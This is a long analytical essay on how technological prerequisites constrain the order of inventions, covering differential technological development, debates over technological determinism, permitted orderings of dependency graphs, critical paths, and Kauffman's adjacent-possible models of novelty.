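# Technological prerequisites and how far they limit changing the order of progress

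## What it means for one invention to depend on another

Most inventions depend on earlier ones. A technological prerequisite is a technology or piece of knowledge that people need before they can make a given invention work, and prerequisites limit the order in which technologies can appear. Nobody could build an electric telegraph before people learned to produce an electric current. This limit interests historians and economists, and it matters to people who hope to develop protective technologies sooner and delay dangerous ones.

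The origins of electronics are an example of such a chain. In the mid-1850s the German glassblower Heinrich Geissler built a hand-operated mercury vacuum pump. In 1857 he made a sealed glass tube containing gas at low pressure, with a metal electrode at each end. A high voltage across the electrodes made the gas glow. Two years later the physicists Julius Plücker and Johann Wilhelm Hittorf observed rays coming from the negative electrode, or cathode, of such a tube. In 1897 J. J. Thomson showed that these cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles, now called electrons. The thermionic diode followed in 1904. It is an evacuated tube in which a heated electrode gives off electrons and another collects them, so current flows in only one direction. *The Universal Tech Tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois's essay in Asterisk on the history of technology, traces this sequence and puts the diode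 at the root of the whole electronic industry.

A dependency graph shows each of these items as a point, with an arrow from each prerequisite to whatever needs it. Several arrows can leave one point. Geissler's tube, for example, also led to neon lighting, X-rays and the picture tube of early televisions. An earlier technology that two later ones both need is their shared precursor. The graph contains no loops, because nothing can be its own prerequisite, even indirectly. Engineers use computers to design better computers, but this creates no loop when each generation of computer has its own point.

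An arrow that means only that one thing "led to" another leaves open whether the second needed the first. A thermionic diode plainly needs a good vacuum and electrodes inside the glass. It is much less clear that it needed Thomson's result, since a device can work before anyone correctly understands why.

### Four kinds of dependence

One way to find out is to take the earlier invention away and ask what becomes of the later one.

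An earlier invention is strictly necessary to a later one if the later one cannot work at all without it. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, gives the examples of the telegraph's need for electricity and the telescope's need for clear glass. People can sometimes see a strict need long before they can meet it. Sandberg cites Emanuel Swedenborg, who observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would require a motor with enough force for its weight. But strict necessity is rarer than it looks, and it depends on how narrowly one describes the invention. Newton's reflecting telescope gathered its light with a metal mirror and used glass only in the eyepiece, so large pieces of clear glass are strictly necessary for a telescope with a large lens but not for every instrument for seeing distant things.

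Often the later invention needs something of a certain sort, and several things will do. A computer needs switching components, and relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve. The vacuum tube was therefore one of several alternative routes to the computer. Strict prerequisites combine with "and", alternative routes with "or":

computer requires (relay or vacuum tube or transistor) and (everything else a computer needs).

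In a plain dependency graph, every arrow marks a requirement, so arrows from relay, tube and transistor to the computer would wrongly mean that a computer needs all three. Adding a point for their shared function, "switching component", fixes this, because any one of the three can fill that function. When an invention has alternative routes, blocking one delays the invention only by the extra time that the next-best route takes.

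In other cases the earlier development makes the later one cheaper. Solar panels generated electricity long before they could compete with coal on price. By Sandberg's figures, their price fell about 20% with every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped, so ten doublings would reduce it to roughly 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). Many uses of solar power depended on that fall, but this kind of dependence is a matter of degree, because a buyer who is willing to pay enough need not wait. Sandberg thinks that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by at least a decade. He also calls them bad examples to generalise from, since each consumed a noticeable part of a superpower's budget under the pressure of an arms race.

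The weakest relation between inventions is inspiration. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen built a camera called the "photographic revolver" to photograph Venus crossing the Sun, using a turning mechanism taken from Samuel Colt's handgun. It inspired the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, whose own "photographic gun" took pictures in quick succession. Marey met Thomas Edison in Paris in 1889, two years before Edison's laboratory produced its movie camera. Nobody knows what passed between the two men, and Asterisk's account claims only that Marey's design seems likely to have inspired Edison's. A notice of the essay in New Books Network's *The Universal Tech Tree* restates this as "without the gun, we wouldn't have the camera". That cannot be right, because photography existed before Janssen borrowed from Colt, and Eadweard Muybridge photographed a galloping horse in 1878 with a row of separate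 cameras and no revolver mechanism. Without Colt's revolver, the movie camera might have come later or looked different, but nothing suggests that it would have been impossible.

One invention has to come before another only if it is strictly necessary for it. Where there are alternative routes, at least one of them has to come first. Cost and inspiration affect when an invention appears. Histories of technology tend to mix all four relations. Fortier-Dubois's database, for example, links two inventions if a source described the later one as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of the earlier one. Treating every such link as a prerequisite would make the order of progress look far more rigid than it was.

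### Why having the prerequisites is not enough

Even a strict prerequisite only makes an invention possible. Someone must also want the invention, pay for the work and think of trying it. Scotch tape went on sale in the 1930s, but nobody used it to peel graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, from graphite until 2004. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and Sandberg attributes the bans' success to the fact that very few people want the technology. Solar power needed patient funding through the years when it could not compete.

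A dependency graph gives the earliest date an invention could appear, which is when the last of its technical prerequisites exists. The actual date may be much later, and the time between the two is the invention's slack. An invention with slack could appear earlier without any change to its prerequisites, but one that appears as soon as its last prerequisite exists can come sooner only if that prerequisite does too.

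Estimating how much slack is typical requires historical evidence, and the anecdotes conflict. Sandberg notes that independent inventors sometimes reach the same result at almost the same time, which suggests little slack. He also describes "sleeping beauties", ideas such as the semaphore line for long-distance signalling, which people knew about long before anyone made the effort to build one. He thinks that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and that their order is therefore highly contingent.

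### Differential technological development

If the order is partly open, people might try to choose it. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), gave this proposal the name differential technological development. He defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. (Later accounts often credit his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the earlier paper already has both the term and the definition.)

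Bostrom came to the idea of changing the order of progress because he was pessimistic about bans. He thought it is probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. For others, such as his example of microscopic machines that copy themselves and destroy as they spread, a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect the rate of development and, potentially, the sequence. In biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless the countries making them are responsible ones.

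A society that fails to delay a discovery might still delay its "implementation", meaning its use or its spread to many people. Bostrom's 2019 restatement, which Wen (2024) quotes in *Differential technology development*, sets the more demanding aim of retarding the "development" of dangerous technologies.

Twenty years after the first paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into a framework for governments and research funders. They consider portfolios of technologies that affect one another's risks, and propose changing the relative timing of their development. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, they distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, and Sandberg's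 example is carbon capture on a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying the risky technology, as sensors and vaccines do against a pathogen. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, and the model case is low-emission energy.

The framework requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", and an example from Sandberg helps explain why they don't claim more. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the framework, keeps the two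 conditions but changes the framework's name.

A further condition is that the dangerous technology must not be a strict prerequisite of the protective one, or of anything the protective one strictly needs. Otherwise the protective technology cannot come first. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets this condition. Mature quantum computers will break most present encryption, but the replacement codes run on ordinary machines, so cryptographers can put them in place before a dangerous quantum computer exists. A vaccine tailored to one engineered pathogen meets the condition less well, because its makers need the pathogen, or at least detailed knowledge of it. A universal vaccine against the pathogen's whole family would avoid this problem, if anyone can make one.

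Sometimes a protective technology, P, is a prerequisite of a dangerous one, D. P then comes first without any intervention, but accelerating P also brings D closer.

A graph may also permit the wanted order even though that order is hard to achieve. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives an example. Some people hope that whole brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, will arrive before other forms of advanced AI because it might be safer. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying one, is not a prerequisite of emulation, so emulation could in principle come first. But both draw on the same research into how brains work, and a project to build an emulation may produce neuromorphic AI on the way, which Bostrom thinks would probably be bad. When two technologies share a precursor, which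 one arrives first depends largely on how much further work each needs.

### Order, gap and prevention

People who speak of steering technology may have any of three aims in mind, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let t(P) and t(D) be the dates at which the protective and the dangerous technology arrive, and let the gap be

g = t(D) − t(P).

The gap, g, is positive when protection comes first. Changing the order means changing the sign of g. Changing the gap means changing its size, whichever technology leads. Preventing D means ensuring that it never arrives.

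Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He argues that if they had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the New World. This is plausible for smallpox, because inoculation did not require modern biology, and Chinese physicians were practising it by 1549 at the latest. It is less plausible for measles, because developing that vaccine required virologists to grow the virus in laboratory cell cultures.

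The time between two inventions can matter even when their order cannot change. If a defence must follow the attack it counters, the world is exposed until the defence is ready, so shortening that time is very valuable. The gap can also be a reason to prefer a particular order for a different pair of technologies. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should come before molecular nanotechnology because it would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology, he argued, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

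Slower deployment can serve the same end. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology as being in either a bad or a good state. Mitigation efforts move it from bad to good at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of its use and t is time. If λ were constant, the expected wait would be 1/λ, or ten years at a rate of 0.1 a year and five at 0.2. In the model, λ falls as l rises, on the assumption that harms are harder to repair once a technology is everywhere. Keeping l low then limits exposure and can also bring the remedy sooner. The assumption seems reasonable for many technologies, though the model is not a test of it.

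A favourable gap in one pair does not help with the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes this point against plans that rely only on accelerating defences. The defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, which is a very strong requirement. The paper accepts that faster defences might still avert some of the risks.

Prevention depends mostly on demand and politics, while order and gap depend much more directly on which technologies need which. Sandberg concludes from his review of past bans that they can work when a technology needs large, costly and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail against things that many people want and can make cheaply in private, and none of the bans he examined was completely effective. He also discusses Bostrom's "technological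 completion conjecture", according to which all important basic capabilities will eventually arrive unless research and development effectively cease. If the conjecture is true, a ban only delays a technology for a long time, and so changes the gap. Prerequisites do help governments enforce a ban when they can be guarded, like the rare material and difficult processing that a nuclear weapon needs.

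## How much reordering a set of prerequisites allows

Some people think the order of progress can hardly be changed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that people will end up with much the same inventions, "in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. They also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Kelly (2010) had already suggested in *What Technology Wants* that inventions would appear in a very similar sequence if history could run again.

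Barnett and colleagues rely on the premises that each innovation builds on earlier ones, as the telescope built on lens grinding, and that economic incentives lead people to make an invention soon after it becomes possible. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can hold the water back for a while, but it will reach the valley floor.

Prerequisites alone give only a partial order, which leaves the order of some pairs of technologies open. If neither technology in a pair needs the other, even indirectly, prerequisites allow either to come first. A claim that the whole order is fixed therefore has to rest on incentives.

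### Six orders out of 120

A small invented example shows how much a graph can leave open. Take five technologies, S, B, C, P and H. S is a shared precursor. One branch runs from S to B and then to P, a protective technology. The other runs from S to C and then to H, a hazardous one. With no prerequisites at all, the five could appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The prerequisites permit six:

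- S B P C H
- S B C P H
- S C B P H
- S B C H P
- S C B H P
- S C H B P

P precedes H in the first three orders and follows it in the others. The graph rules out 95% of the conceivable orders but leaves open whether P comes before H, which is the only question that matters to someone who wants protection first.

Adding one prerequisite can change this. If P also needs C, as a tailored vaccine needs some knowledge of the pathogen, the order S B P C H is no longer possible, and P comes before H in only two of the remaining five orders. If P needs H itself, three orders remain, and H comes before P in all of them.

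Longer branches allow far more orders. If m steps lead from the shared precursor to P (counting P), n steps lead to H (counting H), and no arrows run between the branches, the number of permitted orders is (m + n)!/(m! n!). Two branches of ten steps each can therefore interleave in 184,756 ways. P comes before H in a fraction n/(m + n) of the permitted orders. This fraction measures only how much the prerequisites leave open, and is not the probability that P comes first, because nothing makes all permitted orders equally likely.

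Mathematicians call a permitted order a linear extension. A finite graph without loops always has at least one. *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that counting them is #P-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the graph grows. *Sorting probability for large Young diagrams* (2020) recounts Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks's 1984 proof that, unless the rules fix the entire order, at least one pair exists in which each member comes first in at least 3/11 (about 27%) of the permitted orders. Mathematicians suspect that the true minimum is a third. The case in which P needs H shows that it can't be higher. In that case B can fall before C, between C and H, or after H, so B precedes C in one of the three orders and precedes H in two, and every other pair is fixed.

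Kahn and Saks also conjectured that as width grows, some pair comes ever closer to an even split. Width is the largest number of items none of which needs another. The 2023 survey described this conjecture as out of reach. Aires (2026) claims to prove it in *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*, a preprint dated 28 September that other mathematicians have had little time to check.

These theorems guarantee only that some pair is open. That pair may not be a useful one, and the order of P and H may still be fixed. Aires also constructs graphs of very large width in which no three items come close to an even split among their six possible orders, so freedom to reorder one pair may not extend to a plan involving several technologies.

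### Critical paths and alternative routes

Turning the permitted orders into dates requires a duration for each step. Suppose S takes 4 years, B takes 3, and P, C and H take 2 each, and people start each step as soon as its prerequisites exist. P then arrives in year 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and H in year 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. The gap, here g = t(H) − t(P), is −1, which means the hazard arrives a year before P.

Suppose people can also reach H by another route, which takes 3 years instead of C's 2. They don't use it while C is available. The table shows the results of some interventions.

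| Change | P arrives | H arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| S takes half as long | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Every step takes half as long | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| B takes half as long | 7.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Someone blocks C | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B takes half as long and someone blocks C | 7.5 | 9 | +1.5 |

Halving the time S takes saves two years, more than any other single step could, but both technologies arrive two years earlier, so the gap between them stays the same. General acceleration also leaves the order unchanged, though it shortens the gap. Halving the time B takes saves only a year and a half, but it speeds up only P, which then arrives half a year before the other technology.

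Blocking C delays H by only one year, because the other route takes just one year longer. If there were no other route, blocking C would delay H indefinitely. People who want a longer delay have to block every route or slow a step that all the routes share, such as the last step before H. Each year added to that step delays H by a year. They also have to know what the routes are, and it is easy to miss one that nobody has tried yet.

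Engineers who schedule large projects call the slowest chain of prerequisites leading to a result its critical path. Suppose again that P also needs C. C exists in year 6 and B in year 7, so P still arrives in year 9 and its critical path runs through B. Halving the time B takes now brings P forward only to year 8, the same year as H, because P must still wait for C. Speeding up B further would not help. To get P before H, people would have to shorten P's last step.

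In this version, blocking C would be counterproductive. P requires C and would never arrive, while H would arrive in year 9 by the route that doesn't need C.

If P needs H itself, P arrives in year 10, two years after H, and speeding up B makes no difference. Only shortening P's last step narrows the gap.

Someone who wants to change the gap should therefore work on steps that are on the critical path to the protective technology and that the other technology does not need. Before blocking a step, they should check whether the protective technology needs it. This advice assumes that they know which steps depend on which and that more funding speeds up the work. Neither is certain in practice, and doubling a research budget seldom halves the time.

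### Whether incentives fix the rest

In the example, the prerequisites allow P and H to come in either order. A determinist who claims that their order is still fixed has to show that incentives would always make the same one come first.

One of two observations that Barnett and colleagues offer is simultaneous discovery, as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Kelly's example is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Such cases suggest that an invention tends to follow quickly once its prerequisites exist, but they don't show that the prerequisites had to arrive in the order they did. The electric railway needed railways and electric motors, and would have needed both even if motors had come first. Simultaneous inventors also usually have the same earlier inventions to build on, so their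 agreement is poor evidence about what would have followed from a different past.

Isolated societies are a better test, since they come closer to a second run of history. According to Barnett and colleagues, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated agriculture, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and the concept of zero when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. But this doesn't give the order in which each society developed them. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport.

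Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they learned of zero, whereas Mesoamericans had zero but no carts until the Spanish came. Neither invention requires the other, so the prerequisite graph allows either order.

One reversal is consistent with a claim about "roughly" the same order, but it raises the question of how rough the order may be. Two histories could share the broad sequence from farming to cities to industry and still differ on almost every pair of technologies that a government might want to reorder. Even small differences in timing can matter, since a single year decides the outcome in the worked example.

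Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own conclusion about order by accepting that bans and other barriers can delay a technology, though they deny that people can prevent it. Delaying one technology but not another can change which comes first. If a barrier holds H back by two years and leaves P alone, P comes first, even though H still arrives. Their conclusion holds only if such delays are always too short to matter or affect both technologies equally, and they give no argument for either.

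*Water Above the Ocean* argues that technology largely shapes society, but that people can still delay its progress. It compares this to water, which flows downhill but can also sit in lakes and glaciers, where some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The route to a fixed end can matter as well. Britain was probably bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India came with hundreds of thousands of deaths.

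*Are technologies inevitable*, an essay on innovation policy, concludes that people can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. A technology's early lead often begins by accident and then grows because success attracts more investment. But the regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and inventors can probably find them by many paths. Someone can therefore believe that computers were inevitable without believing that they had to come before, say, a malaria vaccine.

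A more careful form of the argument from incentives is that competition may force firms and states to always take the most profitable step first. This seems plausible for some fields. But profits depend partly on subsidies, laws and research budgets, so anyone who can change those can change which step is most profitable. A determinist would also have to argue that nobody can change them enough to affect the order, and the history of invention can't support such a strong claim about politics.

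### Technologies with and without substitutes

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power, one of the obvious cases of restraint, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at nearly the same cost. They see the true test of restraint as a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, they expect every attempt to prevent it to fail.

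A substitute for H reduces demand for H, which makes H easier to delay. This is easy to confuse with a substitute for C, which makes H harder to delay because it gives people another way to reach H.

Nuclear weapons have no close military substitute, but only nine countries have them, partly because every known way to build one requires closely guarded uranium or plutonium. The number of warheads has also fallen far below its Cold War peak, even though no substitute has appeared. High demand makes restraint difficult, but the degree of difficulty also depends on the prerequisites.

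The other cases in the essay are weaker evidence about order. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case the authorities tried to stop people from copying or using something that already existed, so none shows whether someone could have made one invention come before another.

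Attempts to stop copying don't always fail quickly. China kept a near-monopoly on silk-making for centuries after the Silk Road opened, although silk was so valuable that foreigners had a strong incentive to learn the secret. Secrets travelled more slowly then, so the case is weak evidence about software, but it shows that a strong incentive to copy can go unsatisfied for a long time.

Drago also challenges the distinction. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time either, but governments and investors created one by funding renewable energy while it was uncompetitive. This is his best point, because it means that deliberate effort can move a technology from one of the two classes to the other. The funding shortened the wait for an alternative but didn't reverse the order, since coal came long before cheap solar panels.

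His remaining examples are weaker evidence. The Apollo programme and the donations that founded OpenAI as a nonprofit both pushed a technology ahead of what markets would have paid for. To show that they changed the order of progress, he would have to name a second technology that would otherwise have come first. His general principle, that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, is correct for any two technologies on separate branches. But he would still have to show that a given pair is on separate branches, and he allows that cyber defence could not have come before the internet.

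He also accuses Barnett and colleagues of holding a position that no evidence could refute. They first claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, and later restrict the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. If a society does without a technology, they can always reply that its advantages were not decisive or that it will arrive eventually.

The charge is partly fair. People could try to assess in advance whether a technology would give a "quick, overwhelming" advantage, so the narrower claim is testable in principle. But the essay's treatment of human cloning shows the problem. Barnett and colleagues set this case aside because cloning would take many decades to yield a competitive advantage, and because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That may be a good reason to doubt that the bans will last forever, but for someone who wants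 to change the order in which technologies arrive, a delay of one generation is a great success.

Barnett and colleagues say openly that the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. A company can therefore recruit engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable without being inconsistent, though Drago argues otherwise. (Drago also has a product to promote, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI systems meant to serve individual users.) Still, if a company can hasten automation more than it hastens other developments, it can change the gap between when they arrive.

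Both sides are most concerned with one pair of technologies, AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues expect replacement to win because assistance always needs a person. Someone has to operate a vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended. Drago replies that assistive tools have more potential customers, so their makers can learn faster and cut costs, as the makers of solar panels did. He admits that this is speculative.

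Both expected AI to assist people first and be able to replace them later. Drago wants to use the time in between because the market for assistive tools depends on customers who earn a living, and he fears it will shrink once automation has taken their jobs.

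## The adjacent possible: which inventions are within reach

In the five-technology example, once people have S they can make B or C next, but not yet P or H. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. When someone makes B, it leaves the adjacent possible and P enters. An invention's slack is the time it spends in the adjacent possible.

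Kauffman first applied the idea to molecules and living things. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his chemical definition from the book *Investigations*, in which the adjacent possible consists of molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual". Each new molecule can react with others, so making it puts further molecules within reach. Similarly, living things create niches for other species. Physicists usually begin by listing every state a system could be in. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman wrote with three physicists, replaces this list with the adjacent possible for living systems.

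A chemist can define one step as one reaction, but technology has no such unit. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) argue that ideas too far ahead of their time cannot take hold. Their example is video sharing, which they call impossible when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. But a ten-megabyte clip would have taken about an hour and a half to transfer at that speed. Video sharing was possible then but too slow for almost anyone to want it, and faster connections mainly shortened the wait.

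### An urn that gains new colours

Tria and colleagues, three physicists and the mathematician Steven Strogatz, turned the adjacent possible into a simple model. They imagine an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds what could happen next, and the sequence of draws is what actually happens. It starts with a few balls, all of different colours, and each turn follows three rules:

1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
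2. Put it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If that colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a colour that the urn has never held.

The second rule is reinforcement, the tendency to return to what is familiar. The third is triggering, in which one novelty makes others possible. Drawing a new colour uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so the number of unseen colours rises by ν.

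Suppose the urn starts with three balls, ρ is 4 and ν is 1. The first draw is certain to be new. If it is red, the ball goes back with four more reds and two balls in brand-new colours. The urn then holds nine balls, four of them in unseen colours, so the chance that the second draw is new is 4/9. If the second draw is red, the chance of a novelty on the third falls to 4/13. If the second draw is a new colour, it still falls to 5/15, because even a novelty adds more familiar balls than unseen ones.

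Novelties keep getting rarer in the long run whenever ρ exceeds ν. Suppose a constant share s of draws stayed new. Each draw adds at least ρ familiar balls, while the number of unseen balls rises by sν per draw on average. The fraction of balls in unseen colours, which is the chance of a novelty, would eventually be below sν/ρ. Since ν is smaller than ρ, this is less than s, so the share has to fall.

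If ν is less than ρ, the number of distinct colours after t draws grows roughly in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). When ν is half of ρ, for example, it takes four times as many draws to see twice as many colours. If ν exceeds ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to t. The slower kind of growth is known as Heaps' law in the study of texts, where the number of different words rises more slowly than the length of the text.

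Tria and colleagues found this pattern in all four data sets they checked. The exponent in the table corresponds to ν/ρ.

| Data | Novelty | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 English texts from Project Gutenberg | First appearance of a word | 0.45 |
| 19 million plays by 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm | First play of a song | 0.68 |
| The same plays | First play of an artist | 0.56 |
| Edits to the English Wikipedia up to March 2012 | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 |
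| 140 million tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us | First use of a tag | 0.78 |

None of these is a record of inventions. A song counts as a novelty if it is new to the listener, however old it is.

The team also found that related novelties cluster in time. Songs by the same artist, for example, came closer together than in a randomly shuffled version of the data. To reproduce this in their model, they had to add a rule that favours colours related to the last one drawn. The clustering is good evidence that one novelty prompts another, but prompting is closer to inspiration than to strict necessity, since a listener can play an artist's second album before the first.

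The growth curve is even weaker evidence, because different mechanisms produce it. *Zipf and Heaps laws from dependency structures in component systems* (2018) obtains it from networks of components that depend on one another. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) derives it from the fact that some items are much more common than others, without any model of how novelties arise.

There is a reasonable case that the urn has to grow. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) shows that an urn with all its colours present from the start does not produce the curve. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) discusses an older urn model in which new colours arrive but one novelty does not help bring about the next, and the number of colours grows far too slowly. But the 2018 paper also describes a variant in which a colour gets fewer extra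 copies on its first draw, so that every draw adds the same number of balls. This variant gives the same exponent and makes every reordering of a given history equally likely, so the curve can't show that anything had to come before anything else.

*Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (Taalbi, 2022) quotes Kauffman, who liked the urn model but pointed out that it has no "cross-talk". Inventors often combine several things, but each new colour in the urn comes from exactly one earlier colour, so the model cannot represent an invention that needs two earlier ones.

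### Counting combinations

Kauffman and others proposed a second model, which does start from combinations. They wanted to explain why technology changed slowly for most of human history and then took off with the industrial revolution, as *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) recounts. TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible". Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study this form of it:

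M′ = (1 − μ)M + Σ αᵢ C(M, i), with i running from 2 to M.

M is the number of items that exist now, and M′ is the number one step later. The extinction rate, μ, is the fraction of existing items that disappear or become obsolete at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, so three items give three pairs and one triple. The success rate, αᵢ, is the fraction of combinations of i items that yield something new. The sum counts the new items from pairs, triples and so on, up to the one combination of all M items.

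If the success rate is the same α for every size of combination, the sum equals α(2^M − M − 1), because M items have 2^M subsets and the sum excludes the empty one and the M single items. Suppose people start with two items, every combination succeeds and nothing becomes obsolete. The two items combine to give a third. Three items have four combinations, which brings the total to seven, and the next two steps give 127 and about 10³⁸. These totals include repeats, because the equation adds the old combinations again at every step. Without repeats, the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, so growth is still explosive.

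Lower success rates delay the explosion, which Cortês and colleagues define in their simulations as passing ten billion items. With a success rate of 0.01, it comes after 85 steps, and with 0.0001, after 7,800. For nearly all of this time, the number of items barely grows. The simulations start with two items, which have only one combination, so at a rate of 0.01 the first step adds a hundredth of an item (the equation allows fractions). Each whole item then at least doubles the number of combinations, so the next one takes at most half as long. Starting with ten items instead of two cuts the 85 steps to four.

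Obsolescence makes little difference unless it is fast enough to stop growth. With two items and a success rate of 0.01, losing 0.1% of items at each step delays the explosion only to step 94, but losing 1% prevents it.

*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) suggests that the equation roughly describes the chemistry of the universe, the evolution of species and 2.5 million years of technology. The equation is flexible, which makes this less impressive. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, choose a different form of it for each kind of data. They allow combinations of every size for two lists of milestones in cosmic and human history, but only pairs for world population. They estimate the success rate from the data, and get 0.670 for one list and 0.837 for the other, though the lists cover much the same history. For American patents,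 which have multiplied more slowly than the usual form predicts, they measure progress by the number of technology codes in use instead of by years.

Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that such curves predict dates badly. Using population figures up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have expected the explosion in 300 years, while Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have expected it in 30.

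Taalbi tested the adjacent possible on 3,086 product innovations that 1,493 Swedish organisations launched between 1908 and 2016. The number of product types an organisation had made grew roughly as its total number of innovations to the power 0.587, so one with twice as many innovations had about 1.5 times as many types. Heaps' law therefore seems to hold for technology. The theory also predicts that if organisations could search all the combinations open to them, their rate of innovation would rise more than proportionally with their past innovations, until one firm dominated. Taalbi found such a rise only at first, and a proportional one overall. The likely reason is that firms lack the resources to search most of the combinations, a limit that growth economists also build into their models of new ideas.

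### The shape of history without its sequence

Both models count novelties without identifying them. One of the lists that Bellina and colleagues use dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the wheel to about 4,900. Swapping the two names would not change the fit, because the equation uses only the number of milestones at each date. Likewise, M can be the same at every step whether P or H comes first.

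With a single success rate, the model can represent only general acceleration. To represent the order in which inventions arrive, it would need a separate rate for each combination, and finding out which rates are above zero would amount to drawing the dependency graph.

ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) interprets the theory of the adjacent possible as implying that the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity transforms the planet, was inevitable. In the model, the number of inventions is indeed certain to explode if some combinations succeed and obsolescence stays below a threshold. But this result concerns how many things people invent, and doesn't support the determinist view that they must invent them in roughly one order. It also doesn't give a date for the explosion, and Cortês and colleagues find that the curve shows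 no sign of it before it begins.

### Whether anyone can list what comes next

Kauffman also holds that the adjacent possible is "unprestatable", meaning nobody can state in advance what it contains. Taalbi notes that even in hindsight, nobody can measure its size unless people went on to discover everything in it.

The number of possible combinations is part of the difficulty, since twenty items already have over a million. A computer could list those, but the list wouldn't show what each combination is good for. Someone in the 1930s could have written down "Scotch tape and graphite" without suspecting that the pair would one day yield graphene. Drawing on a review by Sandy Zabell, Loreto and colleagues distinguish events that people have considered and judged impossible, which have a probability of zero, from events that nobody has thought of, which are left out of the calculation.

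In Taalbi's data, the products that Swedish organisations had already made gave some indication of what they would make next. This suggests that Kauffman's claim is too strong, at least for individual firms. It does not refute the claim, because the study's product types come from a standard industrial classification. A refutation would require predicting a kind of product that nobody has conceived, which is much harder than predicting that a firm will enter a listed category.

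If he is right, planned reordering becomes harder, because people can't hold back inventions they don't foresee. The inventions that are easiest to foresee are also those already within reach, which leave the least time to act. Tria and colleagues compare the adjacent possible to the words open to a child learning to talk. Her first word is easier to guess than her hundredth. Still, it is safe to predict that she will learn "serendipity" after "mama", even though nobody can list the words she will learn in between.

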